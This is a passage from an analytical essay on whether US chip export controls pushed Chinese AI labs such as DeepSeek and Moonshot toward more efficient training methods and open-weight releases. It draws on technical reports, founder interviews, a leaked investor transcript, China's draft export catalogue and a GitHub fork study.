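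DeepSeek also used 20 of the H800's 132 processor units for communication, which left about 15% of the units unavailable for calculation. In the V3 report, DeepSeek attributes this to the chip's lack of a separate component for forwarding data between the network and the internal links, rather than to the slow links themselves. The H100 lacks this component too. DeepSeek wrote custom low-level code to get full speed from both kinds of link with only 20 units, and asked chip makers to move the job to dedicated hardware.

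### Fewer bits per number

V3 did most of its training calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, and the numbers take half the space. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits the available range, but then a single outlier can push the ordinary numbers so close to zero that they lose most of their accuracy. DeepSeek scaled the weights in blocks of 128 by 128 and the intermediate results in strips of 128, so an outlier affects only its own block or strip.

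The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

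DeepSeek attributes this defect to Nvidia's Hopper design, which the H100 shares, so export rules did not cause it. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues say no open large model had used it before V3. A lab short of chips had a strong reason to make the effort, but an American lab that does so gets the same theoretical doubling and has more chips to apply it to.

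DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict an extra token at each step so that it would learn more from the training text. This also speeds up inference, because a small extra module can predict the token after next and the main model can check the prediction. According to Zhao and colleagues, 80 to 90% of these predictions are correct, so the model generates text about 1.8 times as fast.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

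One can check V3's training compute from its size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24, slightly higher because it also counts the comparisons between tokens.

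DeepSeek's bill is as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The main run would take 2,048 chips about 54 days. Each chip would perform roughly 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its top speed with 8-bit numbers. These rates are believable, so the arithmetic gives no reason to think this run needed more chips than DeepSeek reported, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

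People have misread this figure. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. The report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The 8-bit tests suggest how quickly those experiments add up. DeepSeek trained its larger test model, about the size of V2, on roughly a trillion tokens. If it used 21 billion parameters per token like V2, each run took about 4% of V3's compute, and the comparison needed two runs, one with 8-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers. The total also leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of serving the model. V3's post-training relied on outputs from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the 5,000 hours don't seem to include training that model.

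The chip-hours used in one successful training run are still useful to compare with those of another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. V3 used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours because, as the calculation above shows, it needed far fewer operations. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 11.5 times as many as V3. Meta got about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip, close to the rate for V3.

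DeepSeek's saving came almost entirely from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion. Through its work on 8-bit numbers and the links between chips, DeepSeek got about as much out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100, even though Meta used 16-bit numbers and a simpler design that was easier to run efficiently. This work was impressive, and V3 would have been more expensive without it, but it mostly made up for a disadvantage. Llama is also a favorable comparison for DeepSeek, because Meta chose a dense design when mixture-of-experts was already available.

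### Kimi K2 and Qwen

Moonshot also used the H800 to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, so K2 is a better test of what the chip led labs to do. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than V3 took. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes an architecture similar to V3's, with latent attention and many small experts.

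The H800's weakness clearly required some response, but not necessarily DeepSeek's workarounds, most of which Moonshot did without. Moonshot rejected DualPipe because a second copy of a trillion parameters would have taken too much memory, and used a simpler schedule that also overlapped most of the communication with computation. It stored some intermediate results in 8 bits but did not calculate in 8 bits, because early tests suggested that doing so might harm the model. It spread the experts over 16 chips instead of 64, so tokens did not have to be sent as far, and dropped the grouping that V3 used to limit where tokens could go.

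Moonshot's main innovation was in the optimizer, the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of text. The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters together and makes the change about equally large in every direction. Moonshot had found that Muon produced considerably better models than AdamW with the same compute. But in a test with a 53-billion-parameter model, some relevance scores in the attention layers rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run.

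Moonshot solved this by checking the highest score in each head after every step. If it exceeded 100, the software shrank the matrices that produced it. For a score of 400, it halved both the matrix that produces the keys and the one for the current token, which brought the score down to 100. K2 then trained without any sudden jumps in its loss. Such jumps can force a lab to repeat part of a run.

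Moonshot says it wanted its model to learn more from each token because high-quality human writing is running out. It also had a language model rewrite parts of the training data. In a test of factual knowledge, an early version of K2 answered 28.9% of questions correctly after training on ten different rewrites once each, and 23.8% after training on the original ten times. Muon saves both compute and data, but rewriting text uses compute to save data, which would be an odd choice if chips were the only shortage.

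Moonshot also measured what it gains from having more experts, using small experiments that suit a lab with few chips. It defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number in use. Reaching a given loss takes 1.69 times as much compute at a sparsity of 8 as at 48, K2's level, and 1.15 times as much at 32, the level of DeepSeek's V3. Going from V3's sparsity to K2's therefore saves about 13% of the training compute.

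Moonshot also gave up a little quality to reduce the computation needed for inference. K2 has 64 attention heads, half as many as V3. Doubling them would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2%, but increased the computation for each new token by 83% in a text of 128,000 tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen team moved to sparse models later. Qwen2.5-72B, its largest open-weight model in the autumn of 2024, was dense, even though American rules had covered the H800 for almost a year. Its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token. This timing fits a lab following DeepSeek's success at least as well as one responding to a new restriction.

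### The 2026 models

By 2026 the labs had largely settled on the same basic design and borrowed freely from each other. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai used DeepSeek's latent attention and a modified Muon optimizer, and reduced the number of layers to 80 to cut communication between experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

These labs did not use their better methods to train with less compute. The last column applies the same formula as before:

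| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The total number of parameters is a poor guide to efficiency. It mostly determines how much memory a model needs, while training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. GLM-5 has fewer total parameters than K2 but took more than twice as much compute to train. A model with 750 billion parameters that matched one with two or three trillion would be easier to host, but it would not necessarily have taken less compute to train.

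Most of the new methods in V4 reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts. Some layers merge the cache entries of every few tokens into one, and each new token attends only to the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, even though it uses more parameters. DeepSeek says it made these changes because reasoning models and agents work through very long texts, and the computation for ordinary attention grows with the square of the length, which is a problem for labs everywhere.

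DeepSeek also saves memory by storing the weights of V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, and it trained the model with that rounding in place so that the model could adapt to it. For now the benefit is mainly in memory, because 4-bit weights don't make the calculation faster on existing chips.

V4 also hides more of the time spent moving data between chips. It splits the experts into small groups and starts calculating for one group while the data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a link of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster one adds little. DeepSeek tested the scheme on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. V4 also no longer limits how many servers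 a token can visit. The scheme makes any chip with slow links more useful, but DeepSeek was not responding to a current rule, because Washington had stopped using link speed as a criterion in 2023.

Kimi K3 goes further in the same direction. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), it uses 16 of its 896 experts, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, for each token. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that most of the model's attention layers have no cache that grows with the text. Each head instead updates a single 128-by-128 table of numbers. An ordinary head with 128-number keys and values would fill the same space after 64 tokens.

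Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient overall as K2, which came out a year earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this figure measures how much the model improves for a given amount of training compute, and that it includes better data as well as the new architecture. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that efficiency across the whole field improves by a factor of two to six each year, so Moonshot's figure is near the low end of normal progress.

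### Which methods chip limits can explain

| Type | Method | Models | Connection with chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works around the H800's links | Training without tensor parallelism | V3 | Direct, and DeepSeek says so |
| | DualPipe | V3 | Partial, since it also reduces idle time on other chips |
| | Limit of four servers per token | V3 | Partial, since H100 clusters have the same slow network |
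| Saves compute on any chip | Mixture-of-experts | All except Qwen2.5-72B and Llama | Fits a shortage of chips but needs more communication |
| | 8-bit training | V3 | Fits a shortage of chips |
| | Muon | K2, GLM-5, V4 | Moonshot's stated reason is scarce data |
| Mainly cheapens inference | Latent attention | V2, V3, K2, GLM-5 | Weak, since the rules did not limit chip memory |
| | Merged or fixed-size caches | V4, K3 | Weak, since long texts are costly on any chip |
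| | 4-bit weights | V4 | Helps with any shortage of memory |
| | Guessing an extra token | V3, V4 | Weak |

Induced innovation predicts that labs economise most on whatever the rules limit. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's links were slow, a reason it probably would not have had with H100s. So the claim that export controls pushed labs toward efficiency is true of some methods. But these workarounds account for little of V3's advantage over Llama. They recovered performance that the controls had taken away, and a lab with H100s could have used the same engineering time for something else.

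The methods that saved the most compute are harder to attribute to export controls. The reports show what hardware a lab used, when it adopted a method and how much the method saved in its tests, but not what the lab would have done with more chips. They also mostly describe methods that worked, and companies decide which reasons to give. A lab that had trained on smuggled chips would be unlikely to disclose it. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their 2025 paper partly to persuade chip makers to change their designs, so they had reason to emphasise the hardware's shortcomings.

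How the labs used their efficiency gains is some evidence of what they would do with more chips. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4 as for V3, and K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2. Moonshot also didn't make K3 cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's prices as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and contrasts this with R1, which undercut its rivals. Moonshot used its better methods to build the largest model it could, as a lab with plenty of chips would also do.

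## Why the labs release weights, according to founders and officials

Labs rarely explain in their technical reports why they release a model's weights, but the people who made that decision have sometimes explained it elsewhere. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has left the fullest record, although he seldom speaks in public. He gave long interviews to Waves, a Chinese business publication, in May 2023 and July 2024. In July 2026, somebody leaked what appears to be a transcript of a meeting he held with investors two months earlier.

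### Liang's interviews in 2023 and 2024

Before DeepSeek, Liang ran High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund that paid for the new company. In the first interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said DeepSeek would share most of its training results publicly. He wanted even the maker of a small app to be able to use a large model cheaply, and did not want a few companies to monopolise the technology. DeepSeek had not yet released anything. The first American controls were seven months old, but Chinese companies could still buy the H800, and High-Flyer already had about 10,000 advanced chips. Yao (2026) recalls in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* that Liang said he bought so many mainly out of curiosity.

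The second interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates and annotates, came out two months after DeepSeek-V2 had started a price war in China and six months before R1 made the company famous abroad. When the interviewer asked about raising money, Liang replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He thought copying the design of Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did, was sensible for a company that wanted to sell applications. But DeepSeek wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, so it had to find designs that gave "stronger model capability with limited resources".

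Twenty-one months after the controls began, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same results. He attributed a factor of two to weaker designs and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from their data. This gap gave Chinese labs a strong reason to improve, but by his estimate scarcity had not yet made them more efficient than the foreign leaders.

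He said latent attention, the method that compresses DeepSeek's cache, began with a young researcher who had studied how attention methods evolved and wanted to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to make it work. The idea apparently came from one person's interest, though a shortage of chips may have made the company more willing to fund those months of work.

Liang did not mention chips when the interviewer asked about openness. Asked how DeepSeek could protect its position if it published its methods, he said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology, and that even OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work.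 He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

This testimony is valuable because Liang gave it before R1's success, so he could not have been inventing a flattering explanation for it. He still had a reason to say it, since a little-known lab that recruits young researchers benefits from looking idealistic.

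### The leaked investor meeting

The transcript is a 42-page PDF that spread on the Chinese internet on 22 and 23 July 2026. Yao says that, according to its notes, the source is a recording of 3 hours and 44 minutes dated 20 May. Software transcribed the speech, AI tidied the text, and nobody separated the speakers. Yao could not find the recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the document is authentic.

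Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reproduces the text, warns that names, numbers and wording may be wrong. In it, Liang says that Z.ai also publishes its models but that its openness feels "forced" (被迫). iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the same document, has "chased" (被追) instead. The characters 迫 and 追 look alike. "Forced" fits better, because Liang goes on to say that openness was not what Z.ai really wanted, but either way this is a competitor's opinion of Z.ai.

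The substance is probably genuine. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the substance. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) could not verify the text for Bloomberg, but their sources said DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang had promised investors DeepSeek would keep developing open-source models.

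Much of the meeting was about compute. Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous month or two. By his account, the largest American models used around 800 billion parameters at a time, against tens of billions in China. DeepSeek trained the largest models its resources allowed, he said, and could not afford to train one as large as the American models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) it was raising.

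He summed up DeepSeek as two years behind the United States with a twentieth of the compute, but in the same passage he also gave the lag as 12 months, 12 to 18 months, and 6 to 12 months. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports a lag of 12 to 18 months, based on minutes of the meeting.

The efficiency claim depends heavily on the length of the lag. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a twentyfold shortage of compute alone accounts for a lag of about 1.7 years, so a lab that is two years behind with a twentieth of the compute has no efficiency advantage. A lag of 18 months implies that DeepSeek is about 1.4 times as efficient as the American labs, and a lag of 12 months implies that it is 3.3 times as efficient. These figures are rough, but they suggest that Liang's summary mostly describes the effect of having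 fewer chips, though it sounds like a boast about efficiency.

Liang nevertheless said that scarcity affects what labs learn to do. According to Momentum Works, a consultancy that translated the question-and-answer session, he said of American labs and costs that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". In Li and Wen's digest, he reasons that a lab with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model if each operation achieves more, but that a big company may not think that way. He also wanted models that ran on Chinese chips and that people could afford while China was short of compute.

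But Liang also gave a reason unrelated to chips. He said a commercial company has little incentive to make its models cheap, because cheap models bring in less money, and that other start-ups did not talk about low cost as a goal. DeepSeek did, he said, because its staff wanted ordinary people to be able to use the models. The other Chinese start-ups face the same American rules, so if Liang is right about them, a chip shortage alone does not make a lab pursue low costs. He is probably unfair to Moonshot, whose technical reports include plenty of work on efficiency, though it has also charged much higher prices.

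### Why openness costs DeepSeek so little

Liang gave investors two reasons for publishing weights. The first was DeepSeek's vision, which he said required openness and held the company together. The second was commercial. He thought AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, too much for any company to keep for itself. He expected a company that tried to meet so much resistance that it would fail, and thought DeepSeek was more likely to reach AGI if it shared the benefits.

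Liang also explained why releasing the weights would not ruin DeepSeek's business. The company prices its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. A server that lasts five years then earns six times its purchase price, before electricity and other running costs. Liang said another company hosting the same model could not make money at this price, because DeepSeek runs its models more cheaply than anyone else. Openness would become a problem if DeepSeek wanted to charge a hundred times its costs, because a host with costs twenty times as high as DeepSeek's could then undercut it.

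Liang's argument shows that rivals have little reason to compete hard on price, but not that hosting DeepSeek's models is always unprofitable. He said that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were "several times" DeepSeek's. Suppose serving some amount of text costs DeepSeek $1 and it charges $6. A rival charging the same price would lose money only if its costs were above $6. If Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were four times DeepSeek's, they could charge $5 and still make a profit, although their equipment would take much longer to pay for itself.

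Some independent evidence supports the size of the margin. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites an early 2025 analysis in which DeepSeek estimated that R1 could bring in $562,027 a day, about 6.5 times its costs, for a profit margin of 545%. The figure was theoretical because DeepSeek did not charge for all the traffic, but it came out more than a year before the investor meeting.

A lab that serves its own model much more cheaply than anyone else can publish the weights without losing many customers, a link between efficiency and openness that the usual backfire story leaves out. If chip limits made DeepSeek efficient, they also reduced the number of customers it would lose by publishing. But Liang had already said he would publish before DeepSeek had any such cost advantage, so efficiency may have helped him keep the policy without being the reason for it.

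Liang told investors that DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing it. He also said that DeepSeek publishes the same weights it runs for its customers. That rules out a better version for paying users, but DeepSeek could still have a stronger model that it uses only for research. By saying "probably", Liang also left some room for a change of policy.

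The audience had reason to worry that a company that gives its product away would never earn much, so Liang had an incentive to play down the cost of openness. The transcript is not quite consistent on this point. In one place Liang says openness has no effect on DeepSeek's business, and in another he describes it as a form of restraint, in which the company gives up some profit to improve its chances of reaching AGI. elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks from the meeting, puts the second version under a heading that calls open source the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. That sounds more like a judgement about DeepSeek's position in the market than a principle.

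The same incentives make other remarks more believable. A founder raising money gains little by telling investors that his company is a year or two behind and cannot afford to train a model as large as its rivals' best. But he has a reason to blame a chip shortage, because investors can pay for more chips. According to ChinaTalk, the minutes also record Liang saying that the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcription is accurate, he was not exaggerating DeepSeek's shortage in that remark.

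Liang spoke openly about scarce compute and blamed it for nearly every gap between China and the United States, but he did not offer it as a reason for publishing weights. If he released models because he could not serve all his customers, he would probably have said so. For DeepSeek, the testimony partly supports the claim that export controls led to more efficient models, but gives very little support to the claim that they led to open weights.

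### Reasons given by Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

Moonshot is a more promising case for the openness claim because it changed its policy. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told a Tencent journalist in early 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably have no good reason to release the weights. He said a company that was behind might have one, since its model was worth little if kept closed. Moonshot kept its main models closed at the time, then released K2's weights in July 2025.

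Yang's remark suggests another way chip limits could lead to openness. If the controls keep Chinese labs behind the frontier, the labs lose less by publishing their models. This could be true even if they had enough chips to serve customers. But a lab can be behind for other reasons, such as a late start, and the controls had been in force for well over two years before Moonshot published K2. DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 better explains the timing.

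In a blog post days after K2 came out, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong explained why the lab had released the model's weights. He first argued that K2 would have received much less attention as a closed service. He added that outside developers had adapted it to run on other hardware within a day, which a company of Moonshot's size could not have done alone. He also said that publishing weights forced the lab to make the model itself good, because anyone could test it without the software that a company can wrap around a closed product. Wong was writing for engineers, some of whom Moonshot presumably hoped to hire, and did not present the release as a response to export controls.

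Chinese labs that want attention abroad also have to overcome distrust. Zixuan Li, who works on product strategy at Z.ai, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that a Chinese company has to be very open for some foreign companies to accept it. Many of them will not send their data to the Chinese company's API but will run the weights on their own chips or through an American host. Z.ai would have this commercial reason for openness even if it had all the chips it wanted. Li's explanation is also more convincing than a general appeal to sharing, because he was describing a disadvantage of his own company.

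Recruitment comes up in nearly every account. Liang said in 2024 that open work earns respect, and in 2026 that it gives his staff a sense of achievement. He told investors that keeping his team stable was the one interest he would not compromise. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that other Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's fame how much an open release could help them attract investment and talent. Chip limits might make good researchers more valuable to a lab that cannot compete on hardware, but American start-ups with no such limits also use open releases to recruit.

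Alibaba, by contrast, sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when other companies use its models even if it gives the weights away. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that large models would be the next operating systems and that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. Google gave Android to phone makers and earned money from the services around it. Alibaba's strategy requires plenty of chips, because the company needs enough computing capacity to serve the customers Qwen attracts. If a chip shortage limits Alibaba's cloud, it weakens the company's main commercial reason for releasing weights.

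Another common argument is that Chinese customers pay so little for AI that a lab loses almost nothing by publishing its weights. Prices in China have been low, but that may be because companies are competing fiercely, not because customers are unwilling to pay more. Liang recalled in 2024 that ByteDance matched V2's price with its flagship model and that other large companies followed, although their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's. At least some customers would evidently pay more. Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek could double its prices with little effect on usage, which would nearly double its revenue.

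Finally, a lab may release its weights because it has too few chips to serve its users. Webster lists this among the motives, writing that limited access to semiconductors makes it hard to meet demand while also training new models. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of the Qwen team, described the same pressure at a Beijing conference in January 2026. He said that American labs devoted enormous compute to next-generation research, while meeting delivery demands took up most of his team's resources. But he was comparing the two countries' chances of producing the next breakthrough, and did not say this was why Qwen released its weights.

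DeepSeek's history does not fit this motive well either. It temporarily stopped accepting new API payments in February 2025 because it had too few servers, but the surge in users came after R1's release and so cannot have caused the release. Liang told investors in 2026 that he had first priced one model high for fear of too much demand, then cut the price to a quarter of that. A company that could not serve its customers would be unlikely to make such a cut. He also said that demand, not compute, would ultimately limit sales to businesses, though his revenue forecast for the year depended partly on buying more chips.

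Labs may still feel this pressure without talking about it. A company that wants customers to rely on its API has good reason not to say that it published the weights because it could not serve the model, so silence about that motive is weak evidence against it. The reasons the labs do give, such as trust abroad and recruitment, would mostly apply without export controls, so it remains possible that a chip shortage made an already attractive policy slightly more attractive.

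### What Beijing has encouraged

The Chinese government supported open source before the chip controls. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of 2017. The phrase meant open-source development and the sharing of technical advances in general. It could not have referred to today's open-weight models, since Google researchers had only just published the transformer. The five-year plan of March 2021 also encouraged companies to open their software code and hardware designs. By then American sanctions had already hit Huawei, so the 2021 plan may partly reflect a wish to depend less on American technology. The 2017 plan came before those sanctions, so it is better evidence that Beijing had other reasons to support open source.

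President Xi Jinping used the older phrase again on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks. Openness was part of the first of the speech's four points, and the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. Xi ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, also gives equal emphasis to development and security. On this reading, the government wants both and has not decided what to do when they conflict.

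Webster infers officials' views from what the government has allowed, which is stronger evidence than Xi's speech to an international audience. Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by informal pressure. It let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider their risks unacceptable. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could change officials' minds, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models take expensive hardware to run.

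None of this shows that the state ordered the labs to release their weights. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", meaning that DeepSeek had to survive as a business. This was not literally true, since a national AI investment fund took part in the funding round he was discussing. State money gives officials more influence over DeepSeek's future decisions, but Liang had announced his policy on openness three years earlier.

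### The draft export catalogue of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, as announced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as the latest step to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington.

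The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and by early December there was no sign that they had adopted the catalogue. But a registration rule in the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the final version comes into force. Anyone exporting a listed technology, whether by selling it or licensing it for use abroad, has to register first and tell the commerce ministry who will receive it, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much it is worth.

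The draft does not ban open weights. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports an exemption for AI technology that is already public through open source or academic papers. New releases are different. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which officials would issue more or less as soon as a company applied. The ministry also explained how it would treat other ways of supplying a model abroad:

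| Way of supplying AI technology abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or methods that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Access to a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Light version of a restricted model on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
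| Other local installation of a restricted model abroad | Licence required |

A company may not export anything in the prohibited category. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, gives the example of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for data that directly concerns national security. The prohibited category also includes AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. The automatic licence presumably does not cover publishing anything in this category, so the draft would limit openness, but only narrowly.

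Yuyuan Tantian also mentions numerical thresholds for restricted models, including more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the first two, with about 10^25 operations for its main training run and 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but to reach 10^26 operations it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro was trained on. A model like K3 would therefore be restricted if passing one threshold is enough, but probably not if it has to pass all of them.

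The draft sets looser rules for publishing a restricted model than for installing it privately on a foreign customer's servers. A lab that wanted foreign companies to run its model could get an automatic licence if it released the weights to everyone, but might have to wait for approval if it sold them to one buyer. If the ministries adopt these terms, Chinese labs will have a new reason to prefer open releases, created by Beijing's export controls rather than Washington's.

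The ministry's stated purpose resembles the non-proliferation rationale for American chip controls. Xie and Huang report that the ministry worries non-state actors or malicious groups could acquire technologies like automated malware and endanger both China and the rest of the world. But Yuyuan Tantian defends open weights on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model takes far less compute than training one and that publishing the weights lets many more people find and fix a model's problems. The two positions are compatible as long as officials think published models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict.

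An automatic licence would still let officials intervene if they changed their minds, since a company would have to apply before publishing a restricted model. The temporary registration has not been a barrier so far. According to Yuyuan Tantian's account of 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and licences for use abroad. The registration gave the ministry advance notice of what the companies were about to send abroad. It did not open a new market for them, since people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

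## Comparisons between countries and between labs

Comparisons can help show what Chinese labs would have done with all the chips they wanted, which founders' explanations of their choices can't establish. If chip limits changed how Chinese labs behave, those labs should differ from labs elsewhere that faced no limits, and they should have changed course when the rules tightened.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change of course by combining records of shared code, research papers, patents and model releases. It concluded that American restrictions are associated with a more open Chinese AI industry that may also be harder to disrupt. The paper claims only an association, but people will cite it as evidence that the controls backfired, so its design deserves a close look.

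### Copies of code around four policy events

On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, programmers who want to work on somebody else's project usually start by copying its repository. The copy is called a fork. Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the first chip controls of 7 October 2022, the tighter controls of 17 October 2023 and the revised rules of 2 December 2024. They measured how far forks rose or fell after each event compared with the week before it.

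For repositories related to language models, forks (copies of a repository) in the China-associated series rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week, or about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories. In the American series they rose by 0.012, or about one for every 83. Chinese programmers might simply have been more active on GitHub in those weeks, so Jin and colleagues subtracted the gap between the two countries for repositories unrelated to language models. They report that the countries diverged most around the events that directly restricted chips.

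The fork records that Jin and colleagues used don't give the programmer's country, so the researchers inferred it from the time of day. They labeled forks made through hour 17 "China-associated" and assigned later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which hours 0 to 17 run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing. But those hours also include the whole working day in London and Delhi, and the morning in New York. Only the remaining six hours, which are the afternoon and early evening on the American east coast, count as American. The "China-associated" series is therefore closer to a worldwide count that leaves out those six hours.

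The unequal windows also affect the size of the result, because Jin and colleagues compare changes in the number of forks, not percentage changes. An eighteen-hour window will normally collect more forks than a six-hour one, so the same percentage rise adds more forks to the longer window. To take invented starting levels, if repositories averaged 1.43 forks a week in the long window and 0.12 in the short one, a worldwide rise of 10% would produce the reported figures of 0.143 and 0.012 without any difference in how the two countries responded.

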